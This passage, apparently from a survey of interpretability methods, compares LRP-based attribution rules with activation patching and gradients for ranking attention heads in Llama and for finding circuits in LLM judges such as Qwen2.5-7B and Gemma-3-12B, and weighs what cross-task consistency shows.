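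Jantsch and colleagues also compared their default settings with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of the Llama model. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they explain by noting that roughly 900 heads have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. These are good results for a method that needs no second prompt. But in the main component test on this task, ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.92, compared with 86.87 for the default settings, so a high score on that test doesn't require a sophisticated attribution method.

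*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies RelP's rules for normalisation, activations and gates to models that rate text. It compares these rules with ordinary gradients for finding the important connections between components in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Both approaches needed similar numbers of connections to reproduce the models' behaviour. The connections found with the LRP rules were more consistent across tasks, overlapping by 52% to 57%, compared with 16% to 42% for gradients.

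Consistency across tasks is an advantage only if the tasks use the same connections. A method that depended too little on the output would also find similar connections for every task, just as the z+-rule produces similar heatmaps for different classes. The two approaches are similarly faithful, which is evidence against a failure that severe. On some tasks, however, the LRP rules assigned the wrong sign to low-ranked connections, and including those connections made the reproduced behaviour less faithful.
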